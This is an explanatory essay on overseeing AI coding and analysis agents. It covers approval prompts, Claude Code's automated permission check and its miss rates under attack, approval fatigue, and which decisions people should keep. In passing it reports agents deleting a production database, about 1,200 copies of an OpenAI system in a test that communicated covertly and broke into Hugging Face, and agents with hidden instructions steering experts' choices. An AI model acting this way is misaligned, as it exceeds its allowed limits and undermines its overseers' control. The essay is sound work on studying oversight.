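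The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Claude Code's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89.0%. Anthropic also reports that this automated check blocked 800 commands that a person had approved, while people refused only 6 that the check allowed. The rest follows by subtraction:

| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
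| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together, the person and the check stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. That is 76 percentage points more than the person alone and 0.6 points more than the check alone.

People caught six of the 116 commands that the check missed, fewer than one would expect even from inattentive reviewers. If they had refused these commands at the same rate as commands overall, they would have caught about 16. Some of the commands probably looked harmless to both the people and the check. A second reviewer is most useful for noticing different things from the first, but here people missed most of what the check missed.

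### How much of this is fatigue?

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. Researchers call the testers' decline *approval fatigue*, in which people who answer prompt after prompt stop paying attention to what they approve.

The trial is weaker evidence of fatigue than it appears. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two percentages come from different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may include the ones who clicked fastest from the start. Fatigue also can't be the main problem, because testers who had barely begun approved about five in six dangerous commands.

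There are other reasons for caution. Anthropic was studying its own product a week before it made the check the default on most of its subscription plans. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, and some may have reasonably assumed that a test environment was safe to break. Someone whose own database was at risk would presumably check more carefully, although Citigroup's trader had a lot at stake and still clicked through a list of 711 warnings.

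### Rejecting actions and rejecting plans

Claude Code users approve 97% of prompts for single actions but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, according to Anthropic's usage data. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many people approve single actions by reflex but look harder at other kinds of question.

That may be right, but the percentages don't show that it is. If 1% of commands were unwanted, a perfectly careful user would approve 99% of them. A plan also contains many decisions. If a user objects to 3% of single decisions and a plan contains 16 independent ones, the user will object to something in 1 − 0.97¹⁶ = 39% of plans without giving any decision more attention. Rejecting a plan is also an ordinary way to revise it, and little work is lost because the agent hasn't carried it out yet.

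A question about a plan changes the agent's course 13 times as often as a question about an action, so someone with time to answer only a few questions has good reason to answer the ones about plans.

An agent's actions can differ from the plan a person approved, though. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. PocketOS's agent found its token in the middle of the task, so a plan approved at the start is unlikely to have included it. Checkpoints during the work might help. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, cite an experiment by Zhou and colleagues in which 48 participants preferred intermediate confirmation to a single confirmation at the end. But the method people prefer may not be the one that catches the most errors.

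Many users have largely stopped answering approval prompts. According to Anthropic, 62% of users had at some point used the mode that skips all prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in that mode. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) finds that inadequate user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported problems with agents and files. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt gave too little information to judge. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains.

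### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review. An AI model graded each one on the severity of any harm and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleted rows in a live database, occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check.

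These are percentages of flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't say how often it flagged sessions of each kind. If the safety system flagged 1,000 of 100,000 manual sessions and 3,000 of 100,000 automated ones, then 63 of the flagged manual sessions and 72 of the flagged automated ones would have contained serious harm, and the check would have done slightly worse despite its lower percentage.

Users also chose which mode to work in. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* suggests manual approval for sensitive work and unfamiliar code, so riskier projects may have been more likely to use it. More careful people may also have been more likely to choose it, which would bias the comparison the other way. The figures still show that serious harm gets past manual approval in people's own projects, which the trial could not show.

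### Prompts in plain language

Independent experiments are scarce. In the most useful one, Yan's *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), 113 Americans from outside the software industry each supervised a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions, such as answering email and arranging a trip to the airport. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task, for instance by reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass.

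People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the seven unwanted actions, more than four times the rate in Anthropic's trial. They took 142 seconds in total, about 8 seconds per action. The prompts described each action in plain language, including the recipient or the amount, which probably helped. Unwanted actions were also far more common, at 7 in 18, so people had more reason to stay alert. Some of the approvals counted as failures may not have been mistakes, since 88% of this group let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, and many may have been glad it did. As in Anthropic's trial, nobody's money or data was at risk.

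For a second group, an AI model let eight of the 18 actions through and passed the other ten to the person, including all seven that went beyond the task. People still approved those seven 46% of the time. Having fewer prompts did not make them visibly stricter. A detector that only asks a person therefore stops an action only if the person rejects it.

The third group wrote rules in advance for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unwanted actions they were asked about. Overall, they blocked only about 40% of the seven unwanted actions. For private information, "never" would have blocked two unwanted actions and nothing useful, but only 10 of the 35 people chose it. They couldn't have known this when they wrote the rule, so "ask" was a reasonable choice even though it protected them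 poorly. All three groups reported feeling highly in control, which suggests that the feeling is a poor guide to how well a system protects people.

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. The practitioners said that how closely they checked an action depended on their trust in the agent, the importance of the task and how much time they had. The researchers warn tool makers against treating repeated approval as a stable preference, because it may only be fatigue. Claude Code's "Yes, and don't ask again" option carries that risk.

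### How the automated check decides

Claude Code's check works in two stages. First, a fast filter gives each action a yes or no, with instructions to err towards blocking. Anthropic found that this filter alone missed 6.6% of its 52 real cases of overreach and flagged 8.5% of ordinary actions. The second stage reasons more carefully about whatever the filter flagged, which cuts the false alarms to 0.4% but raises the misses to the full check's 17%. The second stage therefore prevents about 810 needless blocks per 10,000 ordinary actions, but misses roughly five more of the 52 cases of overreach.

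The check receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic removes these so that the agent can't use them to sway the check toward a bad decision. A person asked to approve an action normally sees the explanations, and people tend to accept a machine's suggestions even when they are wrong. When the check blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

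The full check missed about nine of the 52 real cases (17%), compared with 11% in the trial, probably because real overreach is subtler than a planted command. Anthropic's employees had refused some of the 52 actions at the prompt, so careful people may add more to the check than six catches in 1,053 would suggest. In March 2026, Anthropic called the check "arguably a regression" for anyone who approves every action carefully. But the 52 cases can't show how often people miss overreach, because they were collected partly from people's catches.

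Apollo Research, a British AI safety company working with Anthropic, also found gaps when it tested the check with synthetic attacks. The check missed 12% of them, and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Yan cites a stress test by Ji and colleagues in which automated permission systems missed some overreach when the instructions were deliberately ambiguous.

### Not enough hours in the week

Anthropic says approval prompts can require a developer to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day. Spending eight seconds on each of 200 prompts would take about 27 minutes. Spending two minutes on each, which is a short time to review an unfamiliar script, would take nearly seven hours.

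Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, treats attention as a budget and argues that sending everything to a person can be less safe than sending less. That result comes from a model of fatigue and not from a study of people, but the trial's figures show how it could happen. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions, any of which is equally likely to be dangerous, and a person catches 17% of dangerous actions in the first 50 prompts and 5% after that. Reviewing all 200 would catch

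(50 × 17% + 150 × 5%) / 200 = 8%

of the dangerous ones. If software instead picked out the 20 most suspicious actions, and these included 90% of the dangerous ones, the person would catch 90% × 17%, or about 15%. That is nearly twice as many for a tenth of the work. Blocking all 20 automatically would stop 90%, along with some harmless work.

The shortage is already severe inside Anthropic. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that by August the company's interactive agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, gives the figures by department, which assume a reading speed of 250 words a minute:

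| Department | Hours to read one week's output |
| --- | --- |
| Marketing and communications | 12 |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 |
| Finance and accounting | 43 |
| Engineering and research | 424 |

An engineer who did nothing but read for 40 hours would get through less than a tenth of it. These figures overstate the burden because approving actions doesn't require reading every word, but they also leave out the time it takes to understand the text.

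Waiting for a person's input accounted for 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions, according to Anthropic data reported in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The share of interactive sessions that staff devoted to managing agents rose from 10% to 22%. Hochstein notes that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. It may not matter much, since an idle agent does little harm compared with a person who approves something in a hurry because several other agents are waiting.

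The agents are also bad at showing which requests are urgent. One Anthropic engineer compared them to children who ask for help with a juice box and with a bleeding finger in the same tone.

### When a single approval is worth its cost

An approval prompt pays for itself if the harm it prevents, on average, exceeds the cost of answering it. The break-even point is

harm per dangerous action = cost of one answer / (share of actions that are dangerous × extra share the person catches)

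The table below values a developer's time at $90 an hour. The shares of dangerous actions are invented, and so is the last row's assumption that a careful reviewer catches half of what the check misses. The other catch rates come from Anthropic's trial.

| Situation | Cost of one answer | Dangerous actions | Extra share caught | Break-even harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Routine commands, no automated check | $0.20 (8 seconds) | 1 in 1,000 | 13.6% | About $1,500 |
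| Routine commands, with the check | $0.20 (8 seconds) | 1 in 1,000 | 0.57% | About $35,000 |
| Changes to a live system, with the check | $7.50 (5 minutes) | 1 in 100 | 5.5% | About $14,000 |

With the check in place, approving routine commands by hand is hard to justify. A bad edit to a file under version control won't cost $35,000, because earlier copies are kept. Losing a live database could easily cost more than $14,000, so that command is worth five minutes of review, provided the reviewer actually spends the time checking it. If the reviewer did no better than the trial's testers, the break-even point in the last row would rise to about $130,000.

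Anthropic made the check the default but still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on. By default, Claude Code never automatically approves the deletion of certain critical folders in any mode. People are more likely to read prompts this rare properly, especially if the prompts show what the command will do, such as which branches it will delete and whether anyone can restore them.

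Approving each action is much less effective at catching an error in a setting. If a wrong estimate adds one cent to each of 10,000 purchases, a person who spends eight seconds reviewing each one will work for 22 hours, and every price will look normal.

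## Who really makes the high-level decisions when people work with AI agents?

Reviewing single actions rarely catches an error in a setting, so it matters who chose the setting. People who work with agents usually assume they did. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), the largest body of evidence, analyzes about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. A typical session had about four user prompts, each of which set off around ten agent actions.

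### How a model counted the decisions

Anthropic had an AI model read each transcript and list the meaningful decisions in it. The model sorted them into planning decisions, such as the goal, the approach and the test for when the work is finished, and execution decisions, such as which files to edit and which commands to use. It then credited each decision to the user or to Claude. Planning decisions include targets and measurements, so Claude was choosing some of these as well as acting on them.

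Long chains of actions can mean that the user has handed over the planning. When Claude made more than 80% of the planning decisions, each prompt led to about 16 actions, compared with about eight when the user kept control of execution. But long chains can also mean that the user knows the subject well. Experts' prompts led to about 12 actions each, compared with about five for novices' prompts.

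The 70% figure is uncertain because a transcript shows who stated a decision, which may not be who thought of it. If Claude recommends a database and the user replies "yes, use that one", either of them could get the credit. The figure also counts every decision equally, so a user who picks a website's name, colours and page order while the agent picks how to store customers' passwords is credited with three of the four decisions. Anthropic's classifiers agreed with a stronger reference model on most sessions, but it considers many sessions too long and complex for human labels to settle which model was right. The analysis also leaves out agents that run without a person in the conversation, which make up a substantial share of use.

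### What people want to keep

Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI. Each person considered nine of 45 tasks, one from each of nine areas of life, and rated how much of each task they would want an AI to do if it could do all of it. Respondents chose "none" 16% of the time and "the entire amount" 15% of the time. On a scale from 0 to 4, travel averaged 2.40 and communication 2.37, compared with 1.96 for workplace tasks and 1.51 for mental health and emotional support.

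Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often want an AI to do much of the work while a person keeps the consequential decisions. One participant wanted an AI to find appointment times but ask before confirming any. The written answers only partly support this conclusion. About two-thirds asked the AI to help or work alongside them, but only 8.8% explicitly kept review, approval or the final decision for themselves. The question didn't ask about approval, so others may have taken it for granted.

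Trust predicted these preferences better than the stakes did. For each extra point of trust in the AI, on a five-point scale, participants wanted almost half a point more automation. Whether a task affected other people's well-being made no clear difference once the researchers controlled for trust, the area of life and other factors. The tasks were hypothetical and most participants knew AI well, so other people may want different levels of automation. Still, someone who delegates according to trust could easily hand over a decision with serious consequences.

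### Formal and real authority

The economics paper *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes *formal authority*, the right to make a decision, from *real authority*, actual influence over the decision.

In their model, a boss and a subordinate each try to find out which projects are worth doing. The boss succeeds with probability E and the subordinate with probability e. A boss who knows the options picks a favourite. A boss who doesn't know them approves whatever an informed subordinate proposes, because a blind choice could turn out much worse and the two want broadly similar things. The subordinate therefore decides with probability

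(1 − E) × e

If the boss is informed 30% of the time and the subordinate 90%, the subordinate decides in 0.7 × 0.9 = 63% of cases and the boss in 30%. In the other 7%, neither knows enough to propose anything. The boss has formal authority in every case. If the boss has more proposals to read and so is informed only 10% of the time, the subordinate's share rises to 81%.

A person with several fast agents is in much the same position as the busy boss. *outrunning your headlights*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives an example from research. An agent proposes a statistical analysis with an intimidating name and asks whether to run it. The researcher has no idea what it means but thinks the result might be interesting, so they press Enter.

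### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

Unlike that researcher, who knew that the agent was choosing, the participants in a trial described in Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) had every reason to think that they were making the choices themselves. For the trial, reported in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 specialists in causal inference, the statistics of working out what causes what, analyse data with Claude Code. The work took about an hour, according to Cornelißen's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026). The client was a fictional farming cooperative that subsidised an advisory service for its members. The analysts had to estimate how much the service raised productivity, then recommend extending it to every farm or ending it.

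The analysts had to make four choices of method, each with two defensible options. For each choice, and for the final recommendation, a coin flip secretly determined which option the analyst's agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly, never falsify data, and change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

The analysts sided with their agent on 86% of the method choices, but someone who ignored the agent would still have agreed with it half the time. The trial's other estimate, that analysts were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when their agent favoured it, is easier to interpret. Unless some analysts deliberately did the opposite of what their agent suggested, the coin flip determined about 72% of the choices, or on average nearly three of the four each analyst made.

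The effect on the final recommendation was much smaller. An agent that favoured extending the service made that recommendation 17 points more likely, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.069), though a trial of only 50 people could easily have missed a real effect of that size. But the sides assigned for the four method choices predicted 82% of the recommendations. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time, so knowing the assigned sides added about ten correct predictions in 50. This analysis was exploratory, so it deserves less weight than the 86% result.

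When the analysts justified their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Cornelißen reports that none of them suspected the agent had been assigned a side to argue, and that those who always followed it were as confident as the others.

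### How a choice of method settles the answer

The cooperative's board wanted a productivity gain of about 3–4% before it would extend the service, according to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026). The table shows the four choices from the trial, but its numbers are invented and each row is a separate example.

| Choice | Invented facts | One option | The other option |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What to measure | Yields rise 6%, operating costs 4% | Yield per hectare: +6% | Yield per dollar of costs: +1.9% |
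| How to compare | Enrolled farms were 6% ahead of the rest before the service and 8% ahead after | The gap afterwards: +8% | The change in the gap: +2% |
| Which farms | The enrolled quarter gain 5%, the rest would gain 1% | Enrolled farms: +5% | All members: +2% |
| How to weight | Small farms gain 6%, large farms 2%; large farms are a fifth of the total but grow 80% of the crop | Each farm equally: +5.2% | By production: +2.8% |

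In every row, only one of the two options meets the board's threshold. (In the second row, a good analyst would first adjust the gap afterwards for known differences between the farms, but the data may not include factors such as a farmer's skill.) A reviewer who checks the code will find nothing wrong, because both calculations are correct.

Once the estimate is 2% and the threshold is at least 3%, the recommendation more or less follows from those numbers. The analyst can reach it without help, which may be why the conclusion feels like their own. This may also be why the agent's direct push on the recommendation had so little effect, since little was left to decide by then.

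In the trial, coin flips determined which preferences each analyst's agent had, but ordinary users of one model don't get that variety. Cornelißen reports that when Herdagdelen and colleagues ran the agent with no assigned side, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. If 50 teams used it and followed it as readily as these analysts did, most would reach the same answer for the same reasons, and a reader might mistake that for 50 independent confirmations. The agent's preference would have the same effect as a shared error, even though no single choice was an error.

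### How far to trust the trial

Fifty people did one task with synthetic data for a fictional client, so a bad recommendation had no real consequences. They knew the statistics but were new to farming, and almost a third had two years or less of experience in analysis. The researchers registered their plan after the first 17 participants had begun. The late registration matters for borderline results like the 17-point one, but it could hardly have turned a 50% rate into 86%.

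The instruction to take a side is a bigger limitation. An agent without that instruction might present both options more evenly and so have less influence. But the agent in the trial didn't have to overcome much resistance. In 77% of decisions, it stated its side before the analyst had taken one, and in 39% the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

### Were the analysts wrong to follow?

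Both options were sound, so it was reasonable to follow a well-argued view. An analyst who takes an experienced colleague's advice on which method to use has not made a mistake, and few people would name the colleague in the report. The agent was also good at the work. IT之家 reports that 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it, and that the median time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 with it. The coin flips did not decide who worked without AI, so other differences may explain part of that gap, though probably not all of it.

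This defence works better for some of the choices than for others. How to compare the farms is a technical question, and an analyst can reasonably take good advice on it. Whether to count yield per hectare or per dollar depends on whether the members are shorter of land or money. Weighting by production gives the large farms most of the influence. These last two choices belong to the cooperative, and neither the analyst nor the agent had any special right to make them.

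People may also fail to notice when the advice stops being sound. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues with 233 people making everyday decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy. Some of them consulted an AI adviser with hidden instructions to promote a worse option. In the financial scenarios, preferences for worse options rose by up to 38 percentage points, yet about 79–87% of the people who used these advisers called them helpful, compared with 97.5% for a neutral adviser. The participants weren't choosing within their own profession, and an expert might have noticed more, but the ratings would have given little warning that the advice was bad.

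### Writing down a view first

An analyst could write down a preference before asking the agent anything. People tend to stay near the first number or opinion they hear, which psychologists call anchoring. The note would at least make that first opinion the analyst's own. Wheeler and colleagues cite research by Buçinca and colleagues in which designs that made people think before relying on an AI reduced their overreliance on it, though people found the designs less convenient.

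The trial is less encouraging, because 60% of the analysts who had already taken a side switched when the agent disagreed. Analysts might stick to a written note more than to a passing remark in a conversation, but the trial didn't test that. Even if they don't, the note lets the analyst or a manager count how often the agent changed the answer, which the analysts' own explanations would not have shown.

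The timing of human input matters too. John Horton and Peyman Shahidi found it most efficient to group an agent's tasks together, with human input at the start and the end, according to a summary by MIT IDE, a research initiative on the digital economy. In the farming trial, this would have given the agent all four choices of method and left the analyst with the assignment and the recommendation. That may well be efficient, but it would be a poor way to keep the decision with the analyst.

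### Asking for the other side

The agent in the trial rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option, and the analysts often didn't ask. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, suggests a file of standing instructions for the agent to point out each choice and argue against its own preference. The file applies to every later analysis, so nobody has to remember to ask. It is an open question whether people judge more independently when they see two good arguments instead of one. Wheeler and colleagues cite a study by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations from an AI made people rely on it more without making the joint answers of person and AI more accurate.

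Turner also wants to know how the conclusion would change under the alternatives, and an agent is very useful for this. Four choices with two options each make 2⁴ = 16 versions of the analysis, and software can run all of them. If 15 versions clear the board's threshold, the choices hardly matter. If eight do, the answer depends on the choices, and the analyst can take the important ones to the board. The analyst doesn't have to resist a persuasive argument, which is a large advantage given how poorly the 50 specialists did at that. But someone still has to notice all four choices, because an agent that never mentions one will leave it out of the versions it runs.

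### Adding more agents

Several agents from the same model are unlikely to help much, because the agent in the trial chose the same options so consistently. Different models may not help much either. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) revisits whether immigration reduces support for social policy, a question that many teams of social scientists had studied with shared data. The human teams' beliefs about immigration explained much of the variation in their results. When a prompt gave two coding agents an anti-immigration view, each agent's average estimate only went from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations.

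A user's opinion didn't change the agents' estimates, which is reassuring. But the two agents agreed almost exactly on average, so a researcher would have learned little from the second about how much the answer depends on method. Asking two agents to argue opposite sides might work better than asking both for a neutral opinion. The farming trial shows that one model can argue persuasively for either option, though no analyst in the trial heard both arguments.

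### Keeping skills in practice

People need to know the methods to judge an agent's choice among them, and Bainbridge warned that skills fade when people only monitor. So far, the evidence that this happens to users of AI agents is mostly indirect. Wheeler and colleagues cite a survey in which knowledge workers with more confidence in AI reported putting less effort into critical thinking. Less effort could lead to a loss of skill, but it isn't the same thing, and people may misjudge their own effort.

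Anthropic's coding data give some idea of how losing skill would affect people's results. Sessions in which the user seemed to be a novice ended in verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for users rated intermediate or better. When a session ran into trouble, novices still reached verified success 4% of the time and experts 15%. These figures compare different people and don't show anyone's skill declining. The model also rated expertise partly by whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, so a session that goes badly may make the user look less expert. Most of the gain came between novice and intermediate, which suggests that people need to keep a working knowledge of their field more than complete mastery.

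Skill protects against some problems better than others. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), 20 professionals took the same data-science hiring test with the same agent. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to hand in invalid solutions. Experts finished less, but they more often broke the task into parts and checked the agent's output. In the farming trial, however, neither experience nor self-rated expertise reliably reduced the agent's influence. The two results are compatible because an expert can find the error in an invalid solution, but a choice between two sound methods contains no error to find.

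Practising without the agent on live work would cause delays and errors if unaided analyses are as slow and as flawed as IT之家's figures indicate. Analysts could instead redo a finished case without the agent and compare the choices of method. This would take an analyst about an hour and a half, and after a few cases it would also show which methods the agent usually chooses.

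## Which settings should stay with a human?

According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), it is unclear which decisions the leading AI companies will keep for people no matter how capable their agents become. Anthropic, for example, is considering human approval of "certain decisions" as agents do more of its research, but hasn't said which ones. Researchers, companies and philosophers have suggested choosing based on a decision's level, its consequences, who makes fewer errors, or who has the right to decide, but each of these four approaches gives the wrong answer in some cases.

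### People decide what, machines decide how

*Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues, 2026) describes how agents in supply chains gain autonomy. An agent first takes over carrying out tasks, then deciding what the tasks are, then breaking the goal into parts, and finally interpreting the goal. A person owns the goal at every level.

The best argument for this division is that human attention is scarce. One goal can govern thousands of actions, so an hour spent on the goal usually does more good than an hour on the actions. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) points out that institutions already delegate authority this way, by approving rules rather than each action taken under them.

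However, an agent can pursue an acceptable goal by harmful means. *When the machine should stop and call a human* (Bolling, 2026) describes an example from OpenAI's internal security tests. In July 2026, about 1,200 copies of one system found an unsanctioned way to communicate and together broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents chose this method themselves to carry out a task that people had set. OpenAI could have added "without leaving the test environment" to the goal, but it would then have been deciding part of the method too.

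Dividing decisions by level can also give people work that needs no judgement. HanMag's collapse began when someone typed in the number of days in a year, a value that nobody needed to decide.

Trumpler and colleagues tested their measure of autonomy in a simulated supply chain where each firm orders stock from the next. More autonomy helped the firms furthest from the customer and harmed those closest, though autonomy was only weakly linked to costs overall. How much freedom to give AI over how a decision is carried out may therefore depend on where in the chain the decision falls.

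### People decide what is costly or irreversible

OpenAI's *A practical guide to building AI agents* advises human oversight of sensitive, irreversible or high-stakes actions, such as large refunds, "until confidence in the agent's reliability grows". *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sorts actions into three tiers. The agent takes low-risk, reversible actions alone, tells someone about medium-risk ones, and waits for approval of anything high-risk or irreversible.

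This approach doesn't require anyone to know how good the agent is. If the agent makes a mistake that is easy to undo, the firm learns something and loses little. PocketOS would have benefited, because deleting a database belongs in the top tier.

The approach can fail when small actions add up. Suppose an online shop's agent adds $15 for return postage to every refund, but customers only pay $10 on average. An extra $5 would hardly justify an approval prompt, yet over 20,000 refunds a month it costs the shop $100,000. One could reasonably apply the test to the postage rule instead of to each payment, but someone would then have to count the payments, and neither guide includes that in its criteria.

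People may also want to keep decisions that have almost no consequences. *Who Are We Recommending To?* (2026) gives the example of "What should I watch tonight?" The paper leaves this choice to the person because their preferences are hard to specify and the result is hard to verify.

### Whoever errs less decides

If accuracy is what matters, whoever is more accurate at a decision should make it, whether it sets a goal or a single action. *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2019) applied this idea to diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that doctors diagnose from photographs of the back of the eye. Doctors made errors in about 5.5% of cases and an algorithm in about 4%, but dividing the images between them cut the error rate to about 3.5%.

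The method gives each image a score:

score = doctors' expected error − algorithm's expected error

The algorithm judges the images with the highest scores. If doctors would misjudge an image 10% of the time and the algorithm would misjudge it 2% of the time, the algorithm should judge it. The algorithm made no errors on about 40% of the images, so doctors could spend their time on the others. Part of the improvement came from having several doctors judge the harder images, so that part doesn't show that one doctor would have beaten the algorithm on them.

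*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) tested a similar division with American adults who judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. An AI model estimated the probability that each statement was true. When the model was completely unsure, people were right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for a guess. When the model was confident, people would have done better by copying it. They went wrong mostly because they overestimated their own information.

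The best policy gave people the statements to which the model assigned a probability between 33% and 69%, and automated the rest. It got 74.9% of the statements right, compared with 73.3% for the model alone and 72.3% when people decided every case after seeing the model's estimate.

### Software designed for its share of the cases

If people will decide some kinds of cases themselves, the software should be designed for the others. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) discusses a shopping agent whose user knows how much they need an item but not how the market is doing. The agent has information about the market but not everything about the user. The numbers below come from the paper's general example. Here they represent the most the user should pay in dollars, and 0 means not buying.

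| User's situation | Market 1 | Market 2 | Market 3 | Market 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 8 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 8 | 40 | 0 |
| C | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| D | 8 | 0 | 40 | 0 |

The user can see only the row, and the agent can see only the column. In row C, the user knows the answer is $40. In each of the other three rows, the user's best guess is the row's average, $12, which is often far from the correct answer. An agent designed for all four rows uses the column averages, which are $14, $12, $40 and $10. If the user keeps the decision in row C and leaves the other rows to this agent, the team's average squared error is 54.5.

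The designer can reduce the team's error by ignoring C, since the agent will never handle it. The agent's prices become $5.33, $2.67, $40 and $0, and the team's average squared error falls to about 5.3. If this second agent handled all four rows alone, its average squared error would be 268, compared with 202 for the first. A firm should therefore decide which cases people will keep before it chooses or trains the software, because the model with the lowest error when working alone may not give the team the lowest error.

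### Someone still sets the threshold

Dividing cases between people and software creates a new setting. In the fact-checking experiment, the 33–69% band determined who judged each statement. *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (Cho and Sun, 2026) shows how experts can help choose such a threshold. One AI model answers questions about financial reports and another scores the answers. Experts then judge a sample of the answers that would be released without review, and a statistical test identifies thresholds that keep errors among released answers below 5%.

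The simplest version of such a test checks n independent answers for errors. If at least 5% of released answers were wrong, the chance of finding no errors would be at most 0.95ⁿ, which falls below 5% at n = 59. The full method compares many thresholds at once, so it needs more answers.

As the experts judged more answers, the average share released without review rose from 2.5% to 24.2%, with an error rate of around 1.2%. The experts were setting a rule for later questions, but about three-quarters of those still went to a person.

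All these methods assume that each case has a correct answer, but some decisions don't have one. A refund agent might predict better than any manager how little each customer would accept without complaining. If accuracy were the only test, the agent would set the refunds, and customers too ill or busy to argue would get less. The agent could predict perfectly without anyone having decided that this was fair.

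### Who has the right to decide

In *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (Cato Unbound, 2006), the philosopher David Estlund argued that knowing best does not by itself give anyone authority over others. He was replying to Bryan Caplan in a debate about giving economists more political power, and asked, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" In Estlund's view, expertise justifies political authority only if people with a wide range of reasonable views could accept the claim to expertise. Without that condition, any group that was right about what the laws should be would be entitled to impose them.

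The same argument applies to software that decides between people's interests. Someone who is accountable for a policy can explain it to the people it affects, change it when they object, and lose their job if the policy was indefensible. This matters most when people can't go elsewhere, as with a benefits office. But a shop owner can decide how much postage to refund, within the law, without general agreement.

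The argument for putting an accountable person in charge does not extend to every decision that affects someone. Eye screening affects patients because the result determines who sees a specialist, but if a doctor had to judge every image, there would be about 550 errors per 10,000 patients instead of 350. People can decide once, for all the images, how many false alarms to accept to avoid missing one sick patient. That is a choice of values, whereas whether a particular eye is diseased is a question of fact. Algorithms are also often easier to correct than people once someone finds a problem, according to *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (2025).

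An accountable person also needs real influence. Someone who accepts whatever the agent suggests, as most analysts in the farming trial did, is accountable mainly in name.

### Six questions about a setting

Level and consequences help to identify where a mistake would be expensive. Accuracy and legitimacy are more useful for choosing who should decide. A usable method needs both, which leads to six questions:

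1. How many actions does the setting reach?
2. How strongly does the result depend on it?
3. How soon would an error show?
4. Can the harm be undone?
5. Who has the better information?
6. Is there a correct answer, or a choice of values?

The answers to questions 1 to 4 give a rough estimate of what an error would cost:

likely loss = actions per day × loss per action × days until someone notices × share that nobody can recover

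For question 2, it helps to test both a slightly wrong value and an impossible one, because HanMag's interest rate had little effect until its value removed the limit on prices.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) lists eleven features of a task that matter when handing it over. They include how serious a failure would be, how easily someone can verify the result, whether it is reversible and how far success is a matter of preference. These overlap with most of the six questions, but the list does not include the number of later actions that depend on a decision.

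Question 5 is about information on the particular setting, so general ability isn't enough to answer it. According to *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), the choice between a person, an AI system or both depends partly on how much their information overlaps. A second judge with the same information adds little. It also matters whether the better-informed party gains from a wrong answer. Google's software has more information about ad auctions than any advertiser, but Google can earn more when the advertiser's target is too high.

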